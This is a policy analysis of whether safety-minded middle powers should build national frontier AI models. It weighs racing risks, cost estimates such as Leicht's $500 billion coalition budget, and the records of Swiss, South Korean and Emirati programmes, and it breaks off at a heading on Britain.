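# Should Safety-Minded Governments Build Their Own Frontier AI?

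## The decision and what it turns on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these systems write software, answer expert questions and find flaws in computer networks, and a handful of companies in the United States make the best of them. Many governments elsewhere worry about misuse, accidents and people losing control of the systems, but have no frontier developer at home. Such a government can build a system itself, join others in building one, or rely on other means such as regulation and testing. People who agree about the dangers disagree, sometimes sharply, about which it should do.

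Each system is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training the model. The model first predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing and code, and the training software adjusts the weights after each error. The model then attempts tasks, and further training strengthens whatever led to success. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model.

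Among the inputs to training, countries differ most in compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that trains and runs AI. Since 2022, 72% of it has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). New capacity doubles every nine months, so the global share of a state that buys one large batch of chips and stops will shrink quickly. The chips also need a great deal of electricity.

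Data is harder to count. Public text is available to most developers, but the leading companies also learn from how customers use their products, and they can afford exclusive rights to the practice tasks on which models now improve, as a former member of the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce points out in *Against Comparative Advantage*. Experienced researchers are scarce, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) now do much of the work alongside them. The newsletter writer heeki cites Anthropic's figure that its model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. People are still needed: Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for an employee. But a company with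 the best model can use it to build the next one, while a newcomer has to start with whatever the leaders will sell or others give away.

### Who stands where in December 2026

Three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete at the frontier. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every model to lead it since 2023 has come from the United States. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 at its release in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI measured a steady rise of about 14 points a year over the two years since models began to reason at length before answering, so a country that matched today's best model and then paused would be well behind within a year.

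Chinese developers come next. Dozens of Chinese firms make competitive models (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). One is the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Many of these firms publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the US leaders mostly keep their weights private and sell access.

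Estimates of how far Chinese models trail US ones differ by some months, partly because they are based on different comparisons. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. On hacking skills alone, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

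The liveliest dispute concerned Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, which is based on which answers people prefer. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results on a harder and narrower task, exploiting 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never got far enough to let an attacker run code of their choosing, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Users may like a model's answers as much as a rival's even when it trails on long and difficult tasks, which matter more to a government concerned with dangerous abilities.

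The gap may now be growing again. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to obstruct distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and since 19 November a US rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Unnamed insiders quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that the Chinese company Z.ai has missed the planned date for its next flagship, and that Moonshot's interval between major releases could stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Obstructing distillation could also make it more expensive for anyone else to follow the leaders, since distillation is one of the things that has kept the cost down.

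No other country comes close to the United States and China in frontier AI. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) cites South Korean government figures of 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. The Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. Five US companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

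### Which governments face the question

A safety-minded government gives real weight to reducing catastrophic risk from AI and would give up some speed or advantage to do so. Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large-scale harm, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off. Nearly every government says it wants safe AI, so willingness to give something up is the main test of whether a government is safety-minded.

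Britain is the usual example. Its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and the government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents two years of that work. Britain also considered building a national model, nicknamed BritGPT, but the Foundation Model Taskforce rejected it as a poor use of taxpayers' money. Because that decision was about cost, it is weak evidence of how much advantage Britain would give up for safety. A large AI programme is also likely to outlast the ministers who start it, and they can't bind their successors, so an adviser has to ask whether later governments would keep the same priorities once the AI exists.

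The question mainly concerns middle powers, meaning states or blocs other than the United States and China that have real economic and diplomatic weight. These include the UK, the EU and its members, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The United States and China already have leading developers under their jurisdiction, and their problem is how to govern them. Most poorer states could not pay for a serious attempt. Middle powers have enough money and skill to have a real choice, and some of them hold a chokepoint, a supply that others need and few can provide. Europe supplies the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea supplies much of the fast memory that AI chips need.

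Middle powers are short of nearly everything else. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) says that they do not control compute, weights or access to advanced systems. The claim about weights is too strong, given the Korean models and those of the French company Mistral, but none of these is at the frontier.

Much of the public discussion uses the term "sovereign AI". Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, which could include almost any policy. A stricter definition, AI that a state can develop, run or control without another state's permission, is more useful to an adviser. Building AI at home does not guarantee this independence. Japan's Noetra project, a national effort to make models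 for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it remains subject to American export rules.

### The case against building and the case for it

People who advise against building argue that the safest thing a careful state can do about the AI race is to stay out of it. They worry that developers cut safety work because they fear a rival will finish first. A month spent testing a model is a month in which a competitor may pull ahead, and the pressure to skip testing grows as competitors become more numerous and more closely matched. A new frontier builder adds to that pressure, and its good intentions do little to offset this, because rivals can see what it might achieve far more easily than they can see how careful it is. The newcomer also starts behind and can catch up only by moving fast, under ministers who have spent a fortune and want results. State ownership may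 sharpen the rivalry further. AI Frontiers observes that officials who expect a decisive military advantage from AI will want to have it before others do, and they may assume a foreign government's programme has the same aim. Another set of frontier weights also gives thieves another target.

Supporters of building reply that the race is already under way and that a middle power's absence will not slow it. If several developers are going to reach very powerful AI anyway, supporters would rather one of them answered to a government that cares about safety. They add that a state without its own capability depends on what others choose to show it, and cannot properly test systems, check promises, make demands that others must heed, or protect itself when something goes wrong. Brookings says of Europe's habit of relying on rules that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management".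 Supporters can also point to June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, argued in an interview with Tom Reed that countries that own frontier AI will pull further and further ahead while the rest remain customers, and that allied democracies should build together for about $500 billion over four years.

Supporters of building a national model mostly cite prosperity and national security. These are legitimate aims for a safety-minded government, but every government shares them, and they do not show that building a model would make the world safer. An adviser therefore has to ask whether each claimed benefit requires a home-built model.

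| Claimed benefit | Why a home-built model might help | Cheaper route to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: testing a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour | People who have trained large models know where faults arise | A state institute that tests other developers' models |
| Verification: checking that another state or company keeps an agreement | Inspectors would know what a large training effort looks like from inside | Specialist inspectors, and records of chips and data centres |
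| Bargaining power | Other states have to reckon with a country that can build | A chokepoint, or a large market |
| Protection against failure abroad | A domestic model keeps running when foreign supply stops, and can help in defence | Open-weight models on domestic machines, and several suppliers |

Two government institutes that don't build frontier models jointly tested Kimi K3, a foreign system, within a week of its release. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of their tests, and a supporter of building could reasonably cite that limit as a reason for governments to develop their own models.

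An adviser should start with cost, because it rules out some choices before any argument about safety begins, and the record of national programmes shows whether a plan's budget and dates are believable. The next step is to consider the main harm, which is added racing. It affects everyone, including countries that had no say in the decision, and the greater it is, the more good the project must do. The adviser should weigh the benefits only after that, beginning with evaluation and verification, which can lower the danger for other countries too. Bargaining power and protection serve the builder first, and how much they add to safety depends on what the government would bargain for and whether its own model is any safer than the foreign one it replaces. Finally, the adviser should set out the conditions under which staying out, or building, would work.

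### Why one answer will not fit all

"Building" can mean several things, listed here from least to most expensive: a government can buy and regulate AI, evaluate it, run a research lab, keep a follower model some months behind the frontier, or attempt a frontier project meant to match the best in the world. The harm and the benefits do not rise together as the cost increases. A lab that trains small models to study their faults may teach a government much of what it needs to know to test AI, and it gives the leading companies little reason to hurry, whereas a frontier project would give them a new rival.

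Several writers who take AI seriously hold a middle position. *Against Comparative Advantage* makes a deliberately strong case for national models but still concludes that they should not compete at the frontier. They would be a fallback in case access to American systems fails, and good access to those systems would remain the priority. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns against two opposite errors: assuming that frontier AI will be available when a country needs it, and assuming that taking it seriously means building one's own. This is hard to reconcile with his $500 billion proposal, unless he means the warning for countries acting alone. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* goes further, urging Britain and Canada to deploy AI across the economy and the armed forces instead of competing to build the most general systems.

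The decision also depends on the country making it. A state that controls a chokepoint already has something to bargain with, so it would gain less bargaining power from its own model than a state without a chokepoint would. Britain tests models jointly with the American government, and a country without that relationship has more reason to fear that it will see only what companies publish. Cheap and reliable energy is a growing advantage, as Chatham House notes, which favours some middle powers over others. An EU member can share the cost with other members but must agree with them on where the machines go and who controls the resulting model.

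The decision also depends on how fast a government expects AI to progress, so two safety-minded governments with identical budgets could reasonably choose differently. A government that expects AI to surpass human experts within two or three years would gain little from a four-year construction plan, and might do better to spend the money on testing and on negotiation while negotiation can still affect the outcome. If it expects slower progress, it has time to build, but also more years in which dependence on foreign suppliers could harm it.

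## Choosing what to build, if anything, and what it costs

A government choosing among the five options needs to know what each would cost, how long it would take, what the government would own at the end, and what it still could not do.

Under a buy-and-regulate strategy, a government pays for access to foreign systems, makes rules for their use and pushes firms and ministries to adopt them. It ends up with contracts, a body of law and a workforce that uses AI well. Several well-informed writers think a middle power should spend its money this way. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) call adoption the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* compares Europe with nineteenth-century Germany and America, which were large enough to benefit from technology that Britain had invented.

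Buying can start at once, but the bill grows quickly. Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, estimated in August 2026 that Australian households and businesses spend five to eight billion Australian dollars a year on AI, nearly all of it abroad, and that the sum is doubling every year. In the same lecture, *Why Australia needs to turn compute into Sovereign AI*, he suggested it could reach 20 to 40 billion a year within a decade. At the current rate it would get there in two or three years, so he must expect growth to slow sharply. Most of this is private spending that would continue even if Canberra also built a model, so it is a poor measure of what the policy itself costs.

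Buying AI cannot guarantee supply. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to trusted organisations because the model is skilled at hacking. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) explains that keeping a copy of a closed model on Australian machines would help only temporarily, because each new version needs a new agreement and transfer, and the old copy loses value in the meantime. Lawfare similarly argues that a strategy of pure adoption is economically rational for Europe but leaves it no fallback in a crisis.

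The next option, evaluation, costs far less than building any kind of system. Britain gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The state gets a set of tests, people who know how to run them, and working relations with the developers. Merchant wants Australia's new institute to stick to national security, arguing that a broader one would duplicate work the United States can get elsewhere. That makes sense if the institute is mainly meant to give Australia something to trade with Washington. A government that cares about safety for its own sake might accept some duplication, since a second test can catch what the first one missed. An institute still depends on the access developers grant, and it can't provide a replacement system if a foreign supplier stops supplying one.

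European governments have agreed with private firms to set up a European Future AI Lab with just over €1 billion in initial funding, due to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Its founders want it to work on frontier models, but its budget is about a four-hundredth of what Anton Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. A government can expect such a lab to produce small models, published findings and people who have trained models themselves. Some backers of such labs also hope to find a new method that makes frontier-scale compute unnecessary. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, calls this a long shot, because a company with far more compute and researchers would probably find the method first. This objection is much weaker for a lab that studies how models fail and how to control them, because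 that lab succeeds even if Anthropic or OpenAI copies its results.

A follower model gives the state its own weights, machines to run them and a team that can update them. The most detailed Australian proposal would spend A$4.5 to 5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories", and Merchant concludes that the money would buy a model below the frontier at best. Splitting such sums among many countries makes the problem worse, a point Kostanic (2026) makes in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive*. A follower performs worse than the best foreign systems on the hardest tasks, including some that security services care about most.

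The funders of a frontier project would own a company that could match the three American leaders, with weights that no foreign government could withdraw. Leicht thinks a coalition with a four-year budget might manage this about two years after launch if things go well. Keeping up with the leaders would be a separate challenge, because having a frontier system, in Leicht's words, "helps for about three months".

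### Why published prices differ so much

Estimates of the cost of a frontier model range from around a billion dollars to hundreds of billions, and both can be right. Shen (2026), in *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI*, cites a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, uses similar figures to argue that countries should share the cost of training, because it is large and paid only once, and that each should then run the model for its own users.

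That reasoning holds for a single model, but the final training run is a small part of what a frontier company spends on compute. Leicht says the rest goes to experiments, the further training that makes a raw model useful, and the coding agents that do much of the research. A company that wants to stay at the frontier pays for all of this again with the next model. The pooling argument therefore works well for a follower, but it works badly for a frontier project unless the partners keep paying.

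### Leicht's budget for a frontier project

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* in June 2026, days after the American order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. The essay describes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea might join later if their relations with Washington worsen. The coalition would fund a company organised like an American lab and keep ministers at some distance from it. Leicht invites readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that such a project will never happen, and would prefer that allies supply what they are good at and buy American models. That preference makes the essay easier to reconcile with Leicht's other warnings against building, because Leicht sees the project as the right answer only if access to the frontier proves both vital and unreliable.

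The headline figure is $500 billion over four years. These are the items.

| Item | US$ billion | What Leicht bases it on |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 million top-grade chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | 275–300 | The planned build-out of one major American lab |
| Payments to hold political support | 80 | A judgement of scale, with Covid and energy subsidies for comparison |
| Staff | 65 | Reported pay for top researchers at Meta |
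| Buying existing AI firms | 25 | Near-current valuations for about half the sector |
| Rented compute until the data centres open | 25 | Current rents, such as the $1.25 billion a month Anthropic pays for one cluster |
| Grid improvements and power generation | 10 | No stated basis |
| Electricity | 3 | No stated basis |
| Foreign coding agents for 18 months | 3 | An expected premium price |
| Sum | 486–511 | |

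The five largest items come to between $470 billion and $495 billion, and the three small ones add another $16 billion. That puts the plan somewhere between $14 billion under budget and $11 billion over, so it has no real reserve, which builders of large infrastructure usually need. Leicht includes no separate line for training data, safety testing, or the subsidy the company would need after its first model, despite writing that governments should expect to pay that subsidy.

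Leicht acknowledges that all the figures are guesses. The chip estimate matters most, since it makes up more than half the total. Leicht claims only the right order of magnitude for it and warns that the numbers "might be off by a lot". If it is off by a fifth, the error would exceed the whole budget for buying firms. The staff budget has some slack. Leicht wants 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year, which comes to between $3 billion and $5 billion over four years, but allows $10 billion. The electricity budget looks tight by comparison, because $3 billion at $60 a megawatt-hour would run 5 to 6 gigawatts for about one year. The $80 billion for political support is the least certain figure. It would fund cheaper power for households and industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and direct "dividends" to people who lose out, which Leicht describes together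 as "a package of bribes".

Other writers offer little independent confirmation. Merchant also gives a figure of around US$500 billion, but it probably comes from Leicht. Brookings estimates "several hundred billion dollars" for a joint effort by middle powers, but for a different product, AI used in factories, robots and infrastructure. It also estimates that existing European and national instruments could plausibly raise tens of billions, which matters more to an adviser than the exact total cost.

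The sums look smaller beside what American companies spend. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. In the first nine months of the year the four spent more than $515 billion, more than Leicht's entire four-year budget. Spread evenly, that budget is $125 billion a year, less than the $135 billion to $145 billion that Meta, which is not among the companies competing at the frontier, expects to spend in 2026.

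Leicht objects to this comparison, with some reason. Big technology companies need enough machines to provide software to billions of people, and a new project would do far less of that for most of its four years. But the coalition would still be bidding against these companies for chips, builders and grid connections, with little revenue to help pay. The pace of spending strains even companies with large revenues. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

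Leicht thinks one frontier project needs three million chips, far more than public programmes plan to provide. Japan's Noetra cluster will have less than a hundredth as many. The EU's planned gigafactories would hold a little over 100,000 each, and the tender that opened in July 2026 covers up to seven, so all of them together would supply roughly a quarter of Leicht's figure.

### American chips and American agents

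Leicht's estimate is based on chips that only Nvidia makes, and the US government already has the legal power to stop their export. Leicht sees little reason for it to hold back once the project looks serious. Washington has let some chips go to China partly because a ban would push China to make its own, whereas Europe would go without. Nvidia would like more large customers and might lobby for the project, and a coalition that held enough chokepoints could threaten to retaliate. Leicht also hopes that Washington will not take the project seriously until the chips have arrived. Leicht may be right about American attitudes, but a finance minister would be reluctant to commit $100 billion on that basis.

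The other, newer dependence is on AI agents. In the essay, Leicht expects them to be most of the workers at a frontier lab in 2027, and a newcomer has no good ones of its own. It would have to rent them from the companies it wants to catch, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models. That is the reason for the $3 billion item and for the hope that one of Anthropic's competitors will see a commercial opening. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that published the interview, that a newcomer could build on Chinese open-weight agents, but that this would make catching up harder.

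The two dependencies call for different precautions. Chips keep working once delivered, though they need repairs and software updates, so a project can protect itself by buying early and storing spares. Access to an agent can end overnight, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June. The only lasting protection against that is for the project to train a good coding agent itself, which Leicht would make its first task. Until then, its researchers would work more slowly than their rivals, whose agents would be helping to build better agents.

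This is also why delay costs money. In the interview, which Reed (2026) dates to 19 June, Leicht guessed that starting six months later would add at least $100 billion, because fewer chips would be available, the labs' private agents would be further ahead, and American officials would be more alert to the project. By that rule the price is already close to $600 billion. The rule is a guess resting on another guess, but there is evidence for at least the scarcity. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The target is also rising. If Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year holds, a project that starts now and takes two years must produce a model about 28 points better than today's best.

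### Is a follower model worth having?

Given this cost, most ministers will ask for something smaller, and the usual answer is a follower model. Leicht thinks building one is a mistake whether or not Washington cuts off access to the best systems. If it does, and those systems matter a great deal, a follower is of little use. Its developers can no longer study or distil the best systems, so the gap grows, and being second doesn't help if being first brings decisive advantages. If the best systems stay on sale, importing them is cheaper than building something worse, and the savings can go into using them well. Merchant applies the same argument to Australia.

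In the interview, Leicht adds that "fast follower" can mean two different things. One is a full frontier lab that runs four months behind, which costs nearly as much as a leading lab but never has an exclusive product to sell. The other is a lab that copies the leaders, which is cheap only while there is something to copy. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that as compute gets more expensive, following becomes a less stable business for everyone who tries it. Chinese developers' current trouble with distillation and foreign data centres fits this account.

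The argument is strong, but it holds only if access is either open or shut, and in 2026 access was mostly somewhere in between. Fable 5 was unavailable for a few weeks and then returned. Mythos went first to American organisations and then to selected institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) offers a finer test, in which the right strategy depends on how fast AI is improving and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Where the premium is small, losing access to the frontier does limited damage, because an older model can do the work.

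The premium on having the newest model also varies by task. A model several months old can translate letters, sort applications and summarise files nearly as well as the newest one, but it may be no substitute for finding security holes in software, as Kimi K3's failure on the Chrome flaws showed. So Leicht's case holds for the uses that worry a defence ministry most, but is much weaker for most of what a government does with AI each day.

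Supporters of a follower say it would keep working when foreign supply stops, train people, and hold down prices. It would provide a fallback, but a cheaper one exists. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese open-weight models are available at very low marginal cost, and nobody can recall a copy that a government has downloaded. A home-built follower therefore adds protection only if the state distrusts the foreign weights or developers stop publishing new ones, which Merchant thinks possible as rivalry between the great powers grows. Those cases are serious, especially for sensitive work, and justify a modest premium. A government could start by storing the best open models and the machines to run them.

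Shen accepts that national programmes have improved skills, choice and redundancy, and calls these gains worthwhile. A research lab would provide many of the same skills for less money, but it can't easily teach people to run very large training efforts or keep a model in service for millions of users. The skills argument for a national programme is therefore strongest for a country that expects to need those abilities.

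The price argument is the weakest of the three, at least for a safety-minded government. Charlton reports that the strongest open models already cost about a third as much as frontier ones, so buyers can already bargain. A middle power's follower would hold prices down most if its weights were open, but Leicht's objection would then apply. A reliable open follower four months behind the frontier would give terrorists and hostile states each dangerous ability four months after it first appeared, and defenders would have that long to prepare. A follower with closed weights avoids this danger, but it holds prices down only where its owner sells it.

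Leicht concedes part of this. *The Moonshot* grants that followers provide secure service for uses that don't need a frontier model, and that they allow unlimited further training on private data. It says governments should encourage such companies if ordinary economic policy can do so. The main disagreement is over whether national security justifies spending tens of billions on a follower, and Leicht has the stronger argument there.

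### The case for not trying, and a cheaper way to start

Olivia Shen advises Australia not to build frontier models, because they are prohibitively expensive and the country has few natural advantages. France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have each invested billions without matching the leaders. Performance matters most in national security, where a second-rate model slows a country's defence. Shen wants Canberra to focus on persuading Washington to give trusted allies priority access.

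The billion dollars Shen quotes for training one model is a weak reason on its own not to build, since Australia could find that much. The record of other countries is stronger evidence, though also limited. It shows that spending billions does not buy parity, but most of those countries were building models to follow the frontier, and their experience is little guide to what $500 billion would buy. That hardly matters for a single middle power, because none could raise $500 billion alone.

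Charlton argues that a country can still make a useful start for much less money. A mid-sized organisation can now take a strong open-weight model, train it further on its own data and beat a frontier system at one narrow, valuable task. Charlton says Australian firms already do this, and names medical imaging, mining and agriculture among the fields where Australia has good data. A government that takes this route ends up with specialised models and the people who made them. It does not own the underlying model, and would be left with an ageing one if foreign developers stopped publishing new ones. This route also adds little to the competitive pressure on the leading labs, which matters to anyone worried about racing.

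Charlton, a minister, bases his optimism that open models are catching up mainly on their nearly equal share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That share reflects what OpenRouter's customers choose, often with price in mind, so it is weak evidence of how well open models handle hard problems.

The most direct reply to *The Moonshot* comes from guywj, a newsletter writer who admires it. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj worries that such a complete account of the cost will persuade governments to do nothing. guywj suggests that they build the coalition first, pool what its members supply to the chip industry, and use the coalition to bargain for access to American models. If the bargaining fails, the coalition can turn to building its own. Holding it together is the hard part, whether it bargains or builds.

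The suggestion to bargain first is sensible, but delay would make building more expensive. At Leicht's rate, building costs about $600 billion now and about $800 billion a year later. Suppose the coalition bargains for a year, and let p be the chance that the talks fail and the members then build anyway. The expected cost of bargaining first is then roughly $800 billion times p, plus the small cost of the talks, which is less than $600 billion if p is under about 0.75. Leicht also suggested that the price could reach $1 trillion by the time governments agree, in which case p must be under 0.6. A government that thinks the talks have a fair chance should therefore try them first, unless it believes that a year's delay would put the chips out of reach at any price.

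## Checking the plan against national programmes so far

Nobody has yet tried to spend $500 billion on a public frontier project, so Leicht's budget has not been tested directly. Several governments have spent much smaller sums on their own AI, and their results show what a given amount tends to buy and how long it takes. The programmes are hard to compare from press releases because each government reports the figures that suit it, but an adviser can compare them by asking the same four questions about each.

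The adviser needs to know four things about each programme. The first is what it set out to do, based on announcements made before there were any results, since ministers tend to restate their aims to fit what they got. The second is what it spent, including compute as well as cash, with money already committed kept separate from money that someone hopes to attract. The third is how far its model was behind the frontier on the day of release, compared with both the best closed model and the best open-weight model, which the government could have downloaded for free. The fourth is what the state can now do that it could not do before, because even a mediocre model can be worth its price if the people who made it learned something their government needs.

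### Switzerland's open model

In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Its makers wanted a model that outsiders could fully inspect, that complied with Swiss and EU law, and that worked in many languages. They published the training code, the recipe for the data and intermediate versions of the model along with the final weights. They also left out text from websites whose owners had barred AI companies, even when older collections already contained it. About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

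The programme was cheap. The governing board of the federal universities gave 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028 to the research initiative behind Apertus, and the compute came from Alps, a public supercomputer for Swiss science in general. According to the project's technical report, the main training run for the larger model would take about 90 days on 4,096 AI chips, or nearly 9 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour is worth about $2, the run cost about $18 million. Shen lists Switzerland among the countries that have spent billions on AI, but very little of that can have gone into Apertus.

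On release, Apertus performed at roughly the level of Meta's open models from 2024. That put it more than a year behind the best open-weight models at the time, and further behind the best closed ones. Its makers had never promised to match those models, and they met their own aims. But a government that wanted a fallback in case it was cut off from American models would have done better to download a Chinese one.

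Through Apertus, Switzerland gained people who have trained a large model from scratch on a public supercomputer. Researchers anywhere can also examine the model's whole history, from the raw text to the finished weights, which is rare for a fairly large model. Commercial companies publish far less. Running a model for the public is a separate skill, and the project relied on Swisscom, the majority state-owned telecoms company, to offer Apertus to businesses.

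### South Korea's contest

South Korea aimed much higher. Its government launched a contest to choose national model teams under the banner of "leaping into the world's top three AI powers", as the Korean portal ZUM reported. Each model had to reach at least 95% of the performance of the most advanced systems released anywhere in the previous six months, according to Particle.news' *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*, a summary of other outlets' reports.

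In August 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams from fifteen applicants: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It planned to drop one team every six months, according to asiae.co.kr's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. AJP's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* (2026) reports that the goal was to have two national models by the end of 2026.

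The government pledged about 530 billion won ($390 million), and much of the help came in kind. Particle.news puts the data support for each team at 10 billion won of shared datasets and 2.8 billion won for specialised collections. For chips, the ministry at first leased machines from two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, for the other three to use. After the second round it promised 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to the remaining teams. Even if each of the three gets that many, the state's contribution comes to a thousandth of the chips in Leicht's plan. The companies also have their own machines, but not enough to change the comparison.

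SK Telecom (2025) unveiled its entry, A.X K1, less than five months after the ministry chose the teams. The model has 519 billion weights but uses only 33 billion at a time. Speed like this is a benefit of starting with established companies. LG and Naver had trained large models years before the contest began.

Teams could earn up to 40 points on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), 35 from an expert panel and 25 from users' ratings. LG led the first round in January 2026 with 90.2 points. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported that the ministry removed two teams at that stage instead of one. Naver Cloud had done well enough on the benchmarks but, according to Digital Today, failed the independence test over foreign components and weights that someone else had already trained. The ministry then gave a place to Motif Technologies,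 which it had passed over the year before.

On 18 August 2026 the ministry dropped Motif after one round, by a narrow margin, and advanced LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. The decision surprised people because Motif had recently come first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure that combines many tests (asiae.co.kr, *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation*, 2026). It presumably came first among the Korean entrants, since no Korean model leads the world. Experts and users awarded 60 of the 100 points, so the model with the best benchmark score could still lose.

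These scores compare the entrants with one another, so they don't measure how far Korea is from the frontier. The ministry gave two messages about that gap on the same day. *South Korea advances three teams to final stage of sovereign AI-model project* (Yoo, 2026) reported the official view that the new models were narrowing the gap with leading global systems. The Korean news site mt.co.kr (2026) reported that the ministry was considering a major restructuring of the project because the gap was still significant. Both statements can be true, but officials would have little reason to restructure the project if it were on course for 95%.

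The 95% target has a flaw that other governments could easily copy, which is that its difficulty depends on the test. On an easy test, where every good model scores above 90, an old model would pass. On Epoch AI's index, 95% of the current record of 174 is about 165, a gap of about seven months at the recent pace of progress. A target set in months behind the best available model would be harder to meet by choosing an easy test.

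Korea's gains are real but hard to separate from what its companies would have done anyway. More firms can now train very large models. Dropping teams also concentrates the state's chips, which partly addresses Kostanic's complaint that Europe spreads its money over too many models. A less obvious gain is that ministry officials learned to tell from a company's records how it made its model, a skill any regulator would want, without making a model themselves. Auditors examined technical reports and training logs to decide whether each model was really home-made, according to Particle.news' later summary, *South Korea Advances LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in Sovereign AI Race*.

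### The Emirates' early lead

The United Arab Emirates has come closest to the frontier of these five programmes, though only for a short time. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research body, released Falcon 180B. The model led the main public ranking of open models at the time, and on most tests it fell between OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then ten months old, and GPT-4, then six months old. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud, using about 7 million GPU-hours. In early 2024 the institute's parent body promised $300 million for a foundation to support further open models.

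The lead did not last. In 2025 Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42, a technology group chaired by the national security adviser, released K2 Think, which drew attention for its strong reasoning despite its small size. They made it by further training a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The university later returned to training its own base models, but none has come as close to the best American systems as Falcon did. The most likely reason is cost. In 2023 a few thousand rented chips were enough to train a model near the frontier. Leicht's plan needs more than seven hundred times as many, and each does much more work per hour.

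Abu Dhabi has since put far more effort into compute. In May 2025, G42 and a group of American companies including OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre cluster in the emirate. G42 had already begun to remove Chinese equipment to satisfy Washington, and Microsoft had bought a $1.5 billion stake in it. The US Commerce Department attached security and reporting conditions when it approved chip sales to G42 in November 2025.

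The Emirates therefore end up with a lot of domestic compute, people trained to use it, and a place in American plans. Under the strict definition of sovereign AI, they may be less independent than they were in 2023. Their leaders probably think the trade is worthwhile, and for a rich state with cheap energy it may be. But a government that wants to build its own AI as protection against Washington can't copy this approach.

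### Britain's fund, its chips and a proposal for a model

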